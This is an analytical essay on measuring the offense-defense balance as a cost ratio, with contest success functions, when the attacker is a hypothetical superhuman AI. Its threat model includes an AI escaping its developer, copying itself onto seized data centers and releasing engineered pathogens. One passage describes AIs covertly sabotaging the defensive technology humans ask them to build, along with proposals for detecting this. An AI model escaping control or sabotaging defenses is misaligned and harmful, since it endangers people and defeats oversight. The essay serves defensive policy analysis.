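# Cost-ratio definitions of the offense-defense balance when the attacker is a superhuman AI

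## What the offense-defense balance is, and why a superhuman attacker strains it

The offense-defense balance, a concept from international security studies, describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given pair of opponents and a given goal. Scholars who quantify it often use a cost ratio: the least an attacker must spend to succeed, divided by what the defender has spent.

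Scholars first used the offense-defense balance to explain wars between states, especially why some periods had so many more of them than others. Writers on cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence have since adopted the concept. Some of the writers on AI consider an opponent that the early theorists never did, a machine that outclasses every human institution it fights. Whether the cost ratio is useful for analyzing such an opponent depends partly on what scholars first wanted it for.

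### The security dilemma and the dollar question

Scholars wanted the concept of an offense-defense balance to help explain a problem called the security dilemma. A state that fears its neighbors arms itself, which makes the neighbors feel less safe, so they arm too. This can happen even if no state wants to attack another. The standard account is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), and one of its examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The British often overlooked this threat, though they saw the one from Germany's new fleet very clearly.

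Jervis, a political scientist, asked when the security dilemma is severe and when states can mostly escape it. Part of his answer was that it depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage. He put this in terms of money, asking whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack it. He also asked whether, given the forces that already exist, it is better to strike first. Most later writers treat striking first as a separate matter, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, and the cost ratio developed from the dollar question.

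The cost ratio matters because it affects whether an arms race levels off. Suppose 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. If one state adds $100 million to its forces, its neighbor can feel as safe as before by spending $50 million. If that alarms the first state, it can restore its own sense of safety with $25 million. Each round is smaller than the last, and the whole race costs about $200 million. Now suppose it takes two dollars to offset one. The rounds grow from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million, with no natural stopping point. Jervis argued, without using figures, that when defense is cheap, each side's reaction is smaller than whatever provoked it, and the two reach an equilibrium.

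He concluded from it that if the defense has enough of an advantage, aggression becomes nearly impossible and the lack of a world government matters much less. He limited this conclusion to states "of roughly equal size".

### From a question to a ratio

George Quester, in *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977), and Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), both connected the balance to the number and size of states, reasoning that only large states survive where conquest is easy. For Gilpin, a shift toward offense also means that an attacker needs fewer resources than before to overcome the defense.

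In his 1984 survey, *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, Jack Levy found that writers used the term to mean different things, including the ease of taking territory, the character of the weapons, the resources an attacker needs, and the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis can be interesting under one of these meanings and empty under another. For instance, the claim that war is more likely when offense has the advantage is nearly a tautology if "advantage" means that states have good reason to start a war. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use in theory.

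Lynn-Jones's *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001) still counted four rival definitions of the offense-defense balance. In one, military technology alone determines a single value for the whole international system. Another, from Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), adds doctrine, geography, social order and alliances, and critics called it bloated. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as a cost ratio for one pair of states. In the fourth, Stephen Biddle's, the balance depends mainly on how well armies use the forces they have. Lynn-Jones advised his colleagues to say which balance they meant instead of looking for a single one.

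Here it means the cost ratio, and the plainest statement of that comes from an earlier article by the same Sean Lynn-Jones, *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995). In the passage that Garfinkel and Dafoe quote, a state must invest $3 million in its forces to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million and stays on the defensive. The offense-defense balance is then 3:1. In symbols, with X for what the defender has spent and Y for the least that the attacker must spend to succeed:

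cost ratio = Y / X = $3 million / $1 million = 3

A larger number always favors defense under this convention, but the literature doesn't follow it consistently. Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's spending in the numerator, so a larger number means an easier attack, and their one-third is a 3 here. The number of dollars of defense needed to offset a dollar of offense must also be inverted, so if 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense, the cost ratio is 2. Lynn-Jones conceded that a number that rises with defensive strength should be called the defense-offense balance.

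Lynn-Jones imagined measuring the offense-defense balance at the US Army's National Training Center in California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum and buys whatever conventional weapons and troops seem best, at current prices. The attacking commander buys from the same list with a larger sum. They repeat the exercise with the attacker's budget rising until the attacker wins some chosen share of the runs, say 70 or 90 percent. The attacker's budget at that point gives the balance. A computer simulation could replace the exercise if the army did not want to spend time on it.

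A cost ratio alone does not determine who wins, because the outcome also depends on power, the attacker's total resources divided by the defender's. In an example from Van Evera, the ratio of forces between two states flips from 2:1 in one side's favor to 1:2. If an attacker needs 3:1 to conquer, the change matters little, since neither state could conquer the other before and neither can now. But if an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the state that could have conquered the other can now be conquered by it.

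### Cyberattacks, pathogens and AI

The earliest writers on the offense-defense balance applied the concept only to capturing territory by defeating an army. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply it more broadly, and say that each objective, form of conflict and set of actors has its own balance.

Cyber conflict was the first big extension of the idea. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stays close to the original definition, treating the balance as the comparative investment that victory requires. It notes that an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing, a case in which the ratio is undefined. Others doubt that spending captures enough. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) analyzed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the cyber operation against Iran, and argued that any measure must count an operation's value as well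 as its costs to both sides. She also found that organizational capabilities have a large effect on the balance, which makes it hard to infer the ratio from the technology alone.

The most skeptical of these writers is probably Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, asked how AI might change each, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer. He also found that money is only one way to frame the balance. People use the term for the damage attacks do, the leverage they give a weak country over a strong one, and even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. The data on money are very poor. Lohn mentions earlier work in which cost estimates for offensive operations differed by a factor of a million, and nobody can compute a trustworthy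 cost ratio from inputs like that. For now, the ratio helps people reason about what would make cyberattacks more expensive, but they can rarely measure it.

Biosecurity and AI policy papers use the term even more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports the same view on the grounds that a cure takes much longer to develop than a new pathogen takes to spread, and that an attacker on critical infrastructure needs only one overlooked weakness while the defender has to deal with all of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes shifting the balance toward defense, for example by using AI to patch power utilities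 quickly, so that severe harm continues to require a lot of resources and capability. In this report's terms, the aim is to keep Y high.

Few of these works include calculations, and most of the attackers they discuss are humans with AI tools, whether criminals, terrorists or governments. Lynn-Jones's example could cover these attackers with new prices, but it is less clear that it could cover an AI attacker that fights better than anyone on the other side.

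### The superhuman attacker

A superhuman attacker here means a hypothetical AI that surpasses all human experts and institutions at planning, science and conflict, and acts against human interests. Because this attacker is hostile by definition, part of Jervis's concern does not apply to it. The security dilemma he described arises between states that would leave each other alone if they could be sure of each other's intentions. Reassurance is irrelevant to a hostile attacker, so the remaining question is whether the defense holds.

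A superhuman AI attacker could differ from its victims in resources and in skill. Resources include money, computers, factories, weapons, and people who will do what it asks. Skill is how well a side turns given resources and technology into results, including how well it chooses a strategy. Discussions of powerful AI tend to conflate the two, as if an AI that is vastly smarter than its opponents must also have vastly more resources.

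A more skilled attacker need not be more powerful, in the sense of having more total resources than the defenders. An AI that has just escaped from the company that built it could be far more skilled than any human organization, yet be running on a few stolen servers with almost no money and no factories or troops. The defenders would start with far more resources. The AI might close that gap by earning or stealing resources, and how fast it did so would matter a great deal to the people trying to stop it. History also has many examples of the opposite case, in which a rich but clumsy empire fought a small and capable enemy. When one side has both more skill and more resources, it can be hard to tell which decided the outcome. Biddle attributed Iraq's lopsided defeat in the 1991 Gulf War largely to the far higher skill of the American-led coalition, but other analysts disputed this.

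A gap in resources can make the cost ratio matter less without changing what it means, while a gap in skill puts its meaning in doubt. In the earlier example, the defender has spent $1 million and faces a ratio of 3. An attacker with $300 million and ordinary skill can easily pay the required $3 million and win, and the ratio is still correct. An attacker with $300,000 and extraordinary skill also wins, by finding a route in that no human planner had thought of. Either the ratio was never 3, or it was 3 only for ordinary attackers. If the ratio accounts for differences in skill, it drops to 0.3 or below and describes this attacker as much as it describes the contest. If it doesn't, it stays at 3 even though the defense fails.

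The people who developed the concept mostly had opponents of similar strength in mind. Lynn-Jones's rougher test, which needs no training exercise, is whether technology makes it easy to conquer a state "of roughly equal strength". One of Van Evera's two measures is the chance that a determined aggressor could subjugate a target with comparable resources. His other measure, the resource advantage that an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest, has no such restriction and could sensibly be 1,000. The imagined exercise in California goes further than assuming equal strength and gives both commanders the same price list. For states that is a fair approximation, because military technology tends to spread quickly and the major powers copy one another. An AI that does its own science could use technology that is not on the list, and its victims might have no time to copy it.

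So does the ratio still mean anything against an attacker like this, and if it does, does it matter?

One answer is that the offense-defense balance still matters, as one input among several. Jervis thought that where defense dominates, small and weak states can hold off larger and stronger ones, and he compared fortifications in some periods to the .45-caliber pistol in the American West. Many theorists say the same of nuclear weapons, which let a fairly weak country deter a much stronger one, though by threatening retaliation rather than by keeping attackers out. For AI, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) draws on Geist and Moon (2025) and Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) for the view that rigorous security engineering can minimize the threat even from a superintelligent AI. If that is right, what defenders build still changes the attacker's costs, and sometimes who wins.

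The other answer is that the ratio stops mattering once one side is overwhelmingly stronger. The political scientist Jack Snyder, whom Lynn-Jones quotes, wrote that much imperial expansion needs no elaborate explanation: "the strong conquer the weak because it pays." On this view, an attacker with a thousand times the defender's resources has enough to win whether the ratio is 3 or 30, so a tenfold improvement in the defender's position would not change the outcome.

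## How the cost ratio is defined, and what it leaves out

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) gives the fullest statement of the cost ratio. It defines the balance as the attacker's required spending divided by the defender's, the same Y/X as in Lynn-Jones's example. Most of what it adds is about how to use the ratio.

X and Y are the costs of the forces and leave out what each side loses in the fighting. Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides make the best choices open to them, which keeps differences in skill out of the ratio.

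X is what the defender spends on protection, which is easy to confuse with the value of what it protects. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of $10,000 of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. Dividing the first price by the second gives one in a million, but that isn't the cost ratio, because $10 billion is what the defender stands to lose, not what it spends on protection. A navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than losing the ship, so the post treats the carrier's price as an upper limit on what the drones can cost the defender. If the navy spends $50 million on guns and jammers for each carrier, and an attacker then needs $100 million of drones to sink one, the ratio is 2. One reader fairly objected that this assumes a cheap countermeasure exists, and if there isn't one, the ratio may really be tiny.

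### Power divided by the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann wanted a quantity that converts resources into military capability. Their ratio works like an exchange rate: at a balance of 3, a dollar of attack buys as much as 33 cents of defense. Combined with power, it shows whether an attacker can win. If both sides put everything they have into the conflict and are equally skilled, the attacker wins when

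power / balance ≥ 1

This follows from the definition. The attacker's resources must be at least Y, which is the balance times X. If the defender has spent all its resources, X equals those resources, and dividing both sides by X shows that the attacker's power must be at least equal to the balance.

Here is what happens when a defender with a 3:1 balance in its favor meets three attackers of different sizes.

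| Attacker's resources, as a multiple of the defender's | Power / balance, at a balance of 3 | Outcome at equal skill | Balance the defender needs in order to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | Defense holds | More than 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | Attacker wins | More than 10 |
| 1,000 | 333 | Attacker wins | More than 1,000 |

Suppose the defender now makes its defenses ten times as good, which raises the balance to 30. The three quotients fall to 0.033, 0.33 and 33. The only change in outcome is that the defender now holds off the middle attacker. It was already safe from the smallest and still loses to the largest, so the improvement helped most where the two sides were fairly evenly matched.

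Defenders do not spend all their resources on defense. If the defender spends 5 percent of its resources, then X is a twentieth of what the table assumes, and at a balance of 3 an attacker with 15 percent of the defender's resources can win by committing all of them. This often matters little between two states, because if both spend the same share, the share cancels out. There is no reason to expect it to cancel out against a superhuman AI, because humanity has to feed, house and educate itself out of the same resources, while the AI has to pay for electricity and computers and could put much of the rest into the conflict.

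Skill is the third variable. Glaser and Kaufmann keep it apart from power and the balance, so that a state can do badly in a war for any of three reasons. A crude way to include it is as a multiplier on the attacker's resources:

(power × skill) / balance ≥ 1

An attacker with a skill of 1 is as good as the defender, and one with a skill of 10 gets ten times as much out of each dollar. Nobody can measure skill as a single number, and a brilliant plan may make a whole category of defenses useless instead of stretching a budget. But the formula shows that any one of the three variables can outweigh the other two. A large country that invades a tiny island will probably win even if its generals are mediocre and the beaches are easy to defend. An escaped AI with 1 percent of the defender's resources, facing a balance of 3, would win if its skill were above 300.

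The balance can also outweigh a large advantage in power. When an attacker tries to read an encrypted message by guessing the key, each bit the defender adds to the key doubles the number of keys to try and takes almost no extra computation. An attacker who acquires a thousand times as many computers makes up for only about ten extra bits, and common keys have 128 or 256. Few balances in land warfare are nearly this lopsided, though terrain can help the defender a great deal. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, credited Switzerland's mountains with much of the country's protection during the Second World War. (Historians also point to Switzerland's usefulness to the German economy.) But if an attacker is skilled enough to find a flaw in the cipher, it no longer has to guess the key,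 and the defender's enormous advantage disappears.

In practice it can be hard to tell which of the three decided a conflict. Buterin mentioned in the same interview that Ukraine, with no real navy, had cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia was the more powerful side. Perhaps missiles and sea drones have made large warships cheap to sink for anyone who buys these weapons, in which case the balance has shifted. Or perhaps the Ukrainians were unusually good at using them. The difference matters to a country deciding whether to build warships.

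### What goes into the ratio

Lynn-Jones takes a narrow approach, in which only technology affects the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann take a broad approach, which counts anything that changes how much the attacker must spend. Besides technology, they include geography, the size of the forces, nationalism, and what they call cumulativity, which is how easily a conqueror can use what it has taken to conquer more. Larger forces tend to help the defender on a front of fixed length because they leave fewer gaps for the attacker to get through. Nationalism also helps the defender, because people fight harder for their own country and keep resisting after they have lost.

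The broad approach better predicts who would win, and it is the one to use for an AI attacker because some factors beyond technology, such as cumulativity, could matter a great deal. An army that captures a steelworks may need months to get anything out of it, but an AI that seizes a data center could start running more copies of itself there the same day. The narrow approach would leave that difference out of the balance.

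The broad approach makes the number harder to interpret. *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, a set of letters to the journal *International Security* by Davis, Finel and colleagues, attacked both Van Evera's version of the balance and Glaser and Kaufmann's. In Lynn-Jones's summary, the letters argued that Van Evera had included so many variables that nobody could measure the result. They argued that Glaser and Kaufmann had confused the balance with power and skill, and had ignored interaction effects, in which the value of one side's forces depends on what the other side brings. Anti-tank missiles, for example, are worth a lot against tanks and very little against saboteurs, so it makes no sense to price a defense before knowing what attack it will face.

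The objection about power is partly right. If the size of the forces affects the balance, an attacker that doubles its army changes both the numerator and the denominator of the quotient, so the two are not really separate. Glaser and Kaufmann have a better answer to the objection about interaction effects, because their definition already uses the cost of the cheapest attack that beats a given set of defenses, rather than a fixed price for each weapon.

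In their 1998 article, Glaser and Kaufmann had already answered the general complaint that nobody can measure the balance. Military analysts regularly carry out net assessments, in which they estimate who would win a war between two countries from their forces, terrain and likely plans. Glaser and Kaufmann argue that measuring the balance is the same kind of work, and that critics who think it hopeless have exaggerated the difficulty. An analyst can enlarge the attacker's forces from one assessment to the next, as in Lynn-Jones's imagined exercise in California.

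That is a good reply for two states whose weapons are known and whose armies have fought before. For a superhuman attacker, the analyst would have to guess what the weapons are. How much this matters depends on how close the contest is. If the attacker has 1,000 times the defender's resources and the balance is between 1 and 30, the quotient is between 33 and 1,000, so the attacker wins in every case and a better measurement isn't needed. But if estimates of the attacker's costs differ by a factor of a million, as Lohn reports for some offensive cyber operations, the quotient could fall on either side of 1 even with the same advantage in resources.

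### A pair of opponents and a direction

A cost ratio applies to a particular attacker and a particular defender. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct makes this point in criticizing the habit of speaking about "the" offense-defense balance. It imagines three countries: Countryland, which is flat, Nationplace, which is mountainous, and Stateground, which has a long coast. To take half of Nationplace's territory, Countryland must spend three times what Nationplace spends, so the balance is 3. If Countryland wants all of the territory, the balance drops to 1, because Nationplace's small population can't cover the whole country. Countryland's balance against the exposed Stateground is only 1/2.

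The balance is different when Nationplace attacks Countryland. Nationplace has built its army for attack, and Countryland has no mountains to protect it, so the balance is 1/6. Each of these ratios is a directional balance, and every pair of opponents has two, one for each attacker. For humans and a superhuman AI, one is the cost to the AI of defeating humanity, relative to what humanity has spent on defense. The other is the cost to humanity of destroying or disabling the AI, relative to what the AI has spent on protecting itself. The two need not be similar. For example, an AI with copies hidden on thousands of computers might be extremely expensive to remove but have little ability to attack.

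Multiplying the two directional balances gives the compound balance, which The Course Correct credits to Glaser and Kaufmann. It is meant for opponents either of whom might attack first. Suppose the balance is 1/2 when an AI attacks humans and 6 when humans attack the AI:

1/2 × 6 = 3

The result, 3, is greater than 1, so this pair of opponents favors defense overall. Suppose the humans have invested $600 million and each side can use its forces for either attack or defense. The AI needs half as much, $300 million, to win. The humans need six times what the AI has, so they can win only if the AI has $100 million or less. Between $100 million and $300 million, neither side can defeat the other. The compound balance is the top of that range divided by the bottom, so it measures how wide a range of relative strengths would leave both sides safe from conquest.

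For Countryland and Nationplace, the compound balance is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, and there is no such range. Suppose Nationplace has $100 million. Countryland can conquer it with $300 million or more, and Nationplace can conquer Countryland if Countryland has $600 million or less. If Countryland has between $300 million and $600 million, each could conquer the other, and whoever goes first probably wins. A compound balance below 1 is a good warning that this frightening situation could arise.

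The Course Correct goes further and argues from comparative advantage that both countries have an incentive to attack. Countryland is bad at attacking Nationplace but even worse at defending against it, so it gets more from money spent on attack. I don't think this comparative advantage gives Countryland a reason to start a war. If each side has $100 million, Countryland would lose any attack it launched, because winning would take three times that much.

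The essay lists a confrontation with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, among the cases where humans might feel pressure to strike first. The compound balance is a poor guide to whether they should. In the example above it was 3, which favors defense. But suppose the AI has $80 million today and doubles that every month, while the human forces stay at $600 million. The humans can win only if they attack within about ten days, and in a little under two months the AI will be able to defeat them. This puts the humans under intense pressure to attack at once.

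The same point holds if the two directional balances are swapped, so that the balance is 6 when the AI attacks and 1/2 when the humans do. The product is still 3, but now the AI needs $3.6 billion to win, and the humans can defeat it at any size up to $1.2 billion. The humans have a great deal of time, and could use it to find out whether the AI is hostile. To decide whether to strike first, humans would need to know both directional balances, the current strength of each side, and how fast those strengths are changing.

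### One ratio or many

Lynn-Jones thought that separate balances might exist for the whole world, for a region and for a pair of states. It isn't obvious how to derive the global or regional balance from the balances between pairs. In the essay's story, Countryland builds walls so good that its balance as a defender against Nationplace rises from 1/6 to 1, and the compound balance for the pair rises from 1/2 to 3. But Stateground has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it had never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, and the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1/50.

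The Course Correct tries averaging the two with a geometric mean, the square root of 3 × 1/50, and gets about 1/4. It leaves open whether this is the right method, and there is good reason to doubt it. If Countryland had three more neighbors, each with a compound balance of 3, the geometric mean of all five would rise to 1.1. Defense would then have the advantage on average, even though Stateground could still kill everyone in Countryland. The essay also suggests weighting conflicts by how much harm they would do, or watching for any single conflict in which offense becomes dominant, since a rogue AI could exploit it. The last approach is much more relevant when the attacker can choose where to attack.

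The same problem arises within one conflict, because each domain of attack has its own ratio. An AI could attack humanity through computer networks, with pathogens, by persuasion, or in other ways. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and cryptographer, has argued that AI favors offense for this reason. Rob Wiblin said in his 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin that AI will probably speed up research in every direction, and that even one direction that favors offense could be enough to cause human extinction.

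Buterin replied that one domain where offense dominates "isn't a failure condition", because domains where defense is stronger can compensate. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it is not clear that warfare as a whole favors offense more than it did a thousand years ago.

An example helps show when each is right. Suppose the balance in three domains is 5 for cyberattacks, 2 for persuasion and 1/2 for biology, and the defender has $270 million to divide among them. Suppose also that these ratios don't change with spending, and that the attacker needs to win in only one domain.

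If the defender splits the money evenly, biology gets $90 million, and the attacker can win there for $45 million. The defender can do better by moving money to the weak domain. With $20 million for cyber defense, $50 million for resisting persuasion and $200 million for biology, every route costs the attacker $100 million. No other split forces the attacker to pay more. So strong domains do compensate for weak ones, in the sense that they free up money. But the overall ratio is 100/270, or about 0.37, which is lower than the ratio in the weakest domain on its own. The general formula is

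overall ratio = 1 / (1/5 + 1/2 + 1/0.5) = 0.37

and every further domain makes it smaller. Making cyber defense ten times as good raises the attacker's bill by only 7 percent, to $107 million. The same improvement in biology triples it, to $300 million.

Suppose instead that the attacker must win in all three domains, one after another. The defender can put the whole $270 million into cyber defense, where the ratio is 5, and the attack will cost $1.35 billion. The strongest domain then sets the overall ratio, and the weak ones hardly matter. Wei Dai's argument works if the domains are alternatives for the attacker, and Buterin's works best if they are steps it must complete.

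For an attack with a pathogen, the domains look more like alternatives, since good cyber defense does not stop a pathogen from spreading through a city. Buterin's castle example doesn't help his argument much either, because castles and cannons belonged to the same domain, and builders took generations to work out fortifications that could withstand artillery. A commenter on *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argued that adversaries tend to stay in balance when the advantage shifts slowly compared with how fast they adapt, but that a large, rapid shift can let one side dominate or wipe out the other. An AI that speeds up all of science might cause such a shift.

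Buterin (2025) gave a more detailed answer in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens and then triggers them all at once. His plan is mostly to fix the weak domain directly. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

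These are rough guesses, and an attacker would not be limited to existing diseases. In the 2024 interview, Buterin imagined a plague in which each patient infects 18 others. Dividing by 18 leaves one new case for each old one, the threshold above which an outbreak grows. A slightly more contagious pathogen would still spread, but the attacker would have to do far more work than it would today, which is what raising the ratio means.

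Buterin also sets out conditions for his biological defenses to work. The AI must not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, be able to hack the defenses and switch them off, or have persuaded people that they don't need defenses. He is optimistic about preventing hacking because he expects developers with good AI tools to eventually find the bugs in critical software before they release it. If he is right, an attacker facing strong biological defenses would have to break into well-protected computers before a biological attack could succeed. Cyber defense would then protect the biological defenses but not replace them, because if the air filters and sensors were never installed, an attacker would not need to hack anything.

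All of this depends on the defenders having AI that is nearly as good as the attacker's. Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic when one actor is very far ahead of everyone else, and he wants capabilities to spread so that this doesn't happen. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival AI on humanity's side could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but he doubted that such an AI would exist. He also feared that defenders six months behind would lose, either because the stronger AI thought of something they had missed or because it sabotaged their preparations. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a six-month lag was tolerable because an attacker would also need years to build physical infrastructure.

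Abram Demski, an AI researcher, raised a problem that no choice of ratio can fix. In the scenario, the best AIs are all on the same side, and humans rely on them to invent defensive technology. The AIs could avoid inventing whatever would stop them, or supply a version that doesn't work. Davidson suggested having human experts draw up their own list of promising defenses and treating any good idea missing from the AIs' list as a sign of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that a company's staff would struggle to agree on whether a gap in the list was sabotage or just a difference of opinion. If he is right, a defender who relies on the attacker for defensive technology could spend a very large X and get almost no protection.

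## When the attacker can vastly outspend the defender

If the offense-defense balance stays the same however much the two sides spend, an attacker with a thousand times the defender's resources easily overcomes a balance of 3, or even of 30. In Lynn-Jones's example, $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defense. If that ratio is fixed, $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and doubling both budgets never changes who wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out the assumption of a fixed ratio and showed that it often fails.

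Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest counterexample is a wall. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so the wall adds little to the cost of an invasion. Covering the other half doubles the defender's cost but makes the attacker's task far more than twice as hard. In 1940, France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's war plan depended on the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

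Glaser and Kaufmann's definition leaves room for this, although they didn't draw attention to it. Their ratio applies to the forces the defender has actually deployed, so it can take a different value at each level of defense. To work out those values, an analyst needs a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for each pair of attacker and defender investments. Garfinkel and Dafoe write it as F(A, D), where A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests. The analyst also has to choose a level of success, S*, that counts as a win. The cost ratio for a defender that invests D is then

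cost ratio = (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*) / D

The numerator is Y in the earlier formulas, and D is X. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the inverse of this fraction the ratio-for-success. They also use a second measure, success-from-a-ratio, which is the success the attacker can expect at a fixed ratio between the two budgets. This measure is often more useful for a very rich attacker, because it can almost certainly afford the attack and the main uncertainty is how much its spending will achieve.

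### Ratios and differences

The most common contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who was studying lobbying and other competitions for government favors. If p is the attacker's chance of winning, his formula is

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

Economists call this the ratio form, because only the ratio between the budgets matters. The exponent m determines how decisive a spending advantage is. At m = 1, an attacker that spends 1,000 times as much as the defender wins with probability 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 percent. At m = 0.5 its chance is 97 percent, and at m = 3 the defender has about one chance in a billion. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that as m goes to infinity the formula becomes a standard model of combat, Lanchester's equations, in which the larger force always wins.

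Lynn-Jones's fixed ratio is a special case of the same formula. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe versions with a built-in advantage for one side. If each dollar of defense counts as three, the formula becomes

p = A^m / (A^m + (3D)^m)

When m is very large, the attacker always wins if it spends more than three times as much as the defender and always loses if it spends less, as in Lynn-Jones's example. When m is 1, luck plays a part, and an attacker that outspends the defender 1,000 to 1 wins 99.7 percent of the time. If the defender makes its defenses ten times as good, so that each of its dollars counts as 30 of the attacker's, the attacker still wins 97.1 percent of the time. The defender's chance of survival rises from 0.3 percent to 2.9 percent, which is almost a tenfold increase but a gain of only 2.6 percentage points.

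Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form was wrong for many wars. Military experience suggested to him that a side gains most when its forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. In the ratio form, the steepest gains come earlier. At m = 3, for example, they come when a side has about 79 percent of its opponent's forces, and each further addition helps less than the one before. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the budgets:

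p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − A)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and k determines how much a given gap matters. In this difference form, adding the same amount to both budgets has no effect, but doubling both doubles the gap, which can have a large effect.

In the difference form, a 1,000:1 spending advantage does not give the attacker a fixed chance of winning. With k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer used, an attacker who spends 10 against a defender's 0.01 has a lead of almost 10 and wins 60 percent of the time. An attacker who spends 1,000 against a defender's 1 is practically certain to win. The cost ratio also changes with the size of the budgets. This table shows the ratio an attacker needs for a 90 percent chance of winning.

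| Defender's budget | Cost ratio, ratio form (m = 1) | Cost ratio, difference form (k = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1.005 |

The attacker always needs to outspend the defender by about 55, so the required cost ratio is about 6.5 when the defender spends 10 and about 1.006 when the defender spends 10,000. The ratio approaches 1 as budgets grow, and when both sides have very large budgets, an advantage of a few percent is enough.

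It is hard to say whether the ratio form or the difference form is right. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both from general assumptions about how contests work, and Jia and colleagues show that the choice can depend on how luck enters. Suppose a side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, as when a storm sinks a fifth of a fleet, whatever the fleet's size. For suitable random factors, this leads to the ratio form. If luck instead adds or subtracts an amount unrelated to spending, it can lead to the difference form, and a large enough spending gap outweighs the luck. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, suggest that additive luck may be as plausible as multiplicative luck, depending on the application.

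The formulas also differ less sharply than the table suggests. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, found a family of difference forms whose results can stay the same when all budgets grow in proportion. For example, a gap measured as a share of total spending doesn't change when both sides double their budgets.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit battles on uniform ground, where both sides have full information and weapons don't wear out. He expected the difference form to fit wars in which the losers have places to hide and the winners lack information, get tired or have other things to do. A superhuman AI would presumably know more than a human army and would not get tired, which removes two reasons for preferring the difference form, though the losers might still have places to hide, at least for a while.

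The two formulas also differ on what happens to a side that spends nothing. In the ratio form, it loses everything to an opponent that spends anything at all, but in the difference form it keeps a share. In Hirshleifer's example, one side values the prize at 400 and spends about 66, while the other values it at 100, spends nothing, and still ends up with 6.7 percent of it. He argued that surrender can make sense even when the opponent is impossible to appease, because the victor has to spend resources to find and extract everything it might take. That could be true of an AI that wants most of humanity's resources, but surrender would not help against one that wants everyone dead.

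To support his view of combat, Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. The returns to extra troops began to diminish close to the point where the two sides were equal, and Dupuy attributed the slight difference from that point to more effective German units. This supports the difference form for armies of similar size, but provides little evidence about a contest at 1,000:1.

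The ratio form follows directly from how some contests work. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker and a defender racing to find the same software flaw, each at a rate that depends on its effort. The attacker's chance of finding it first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is Tullock's formula with m = 1.

In both formulas, more spending always improves the attacker's chances, and with enough money it can get as close to certain victory as it likes. The defender can only raise how much this takes. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models show that some contests may not work this way, so even a very rich attacker may not be able to beat every defense.

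### Finding every software flaw

One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models describes the hunt for zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left to find, and the two sides search independently, so a flaw the attacker finds is no more or less likely than any other to be one the defender has found. The expected number of zero days, E[S], is

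E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

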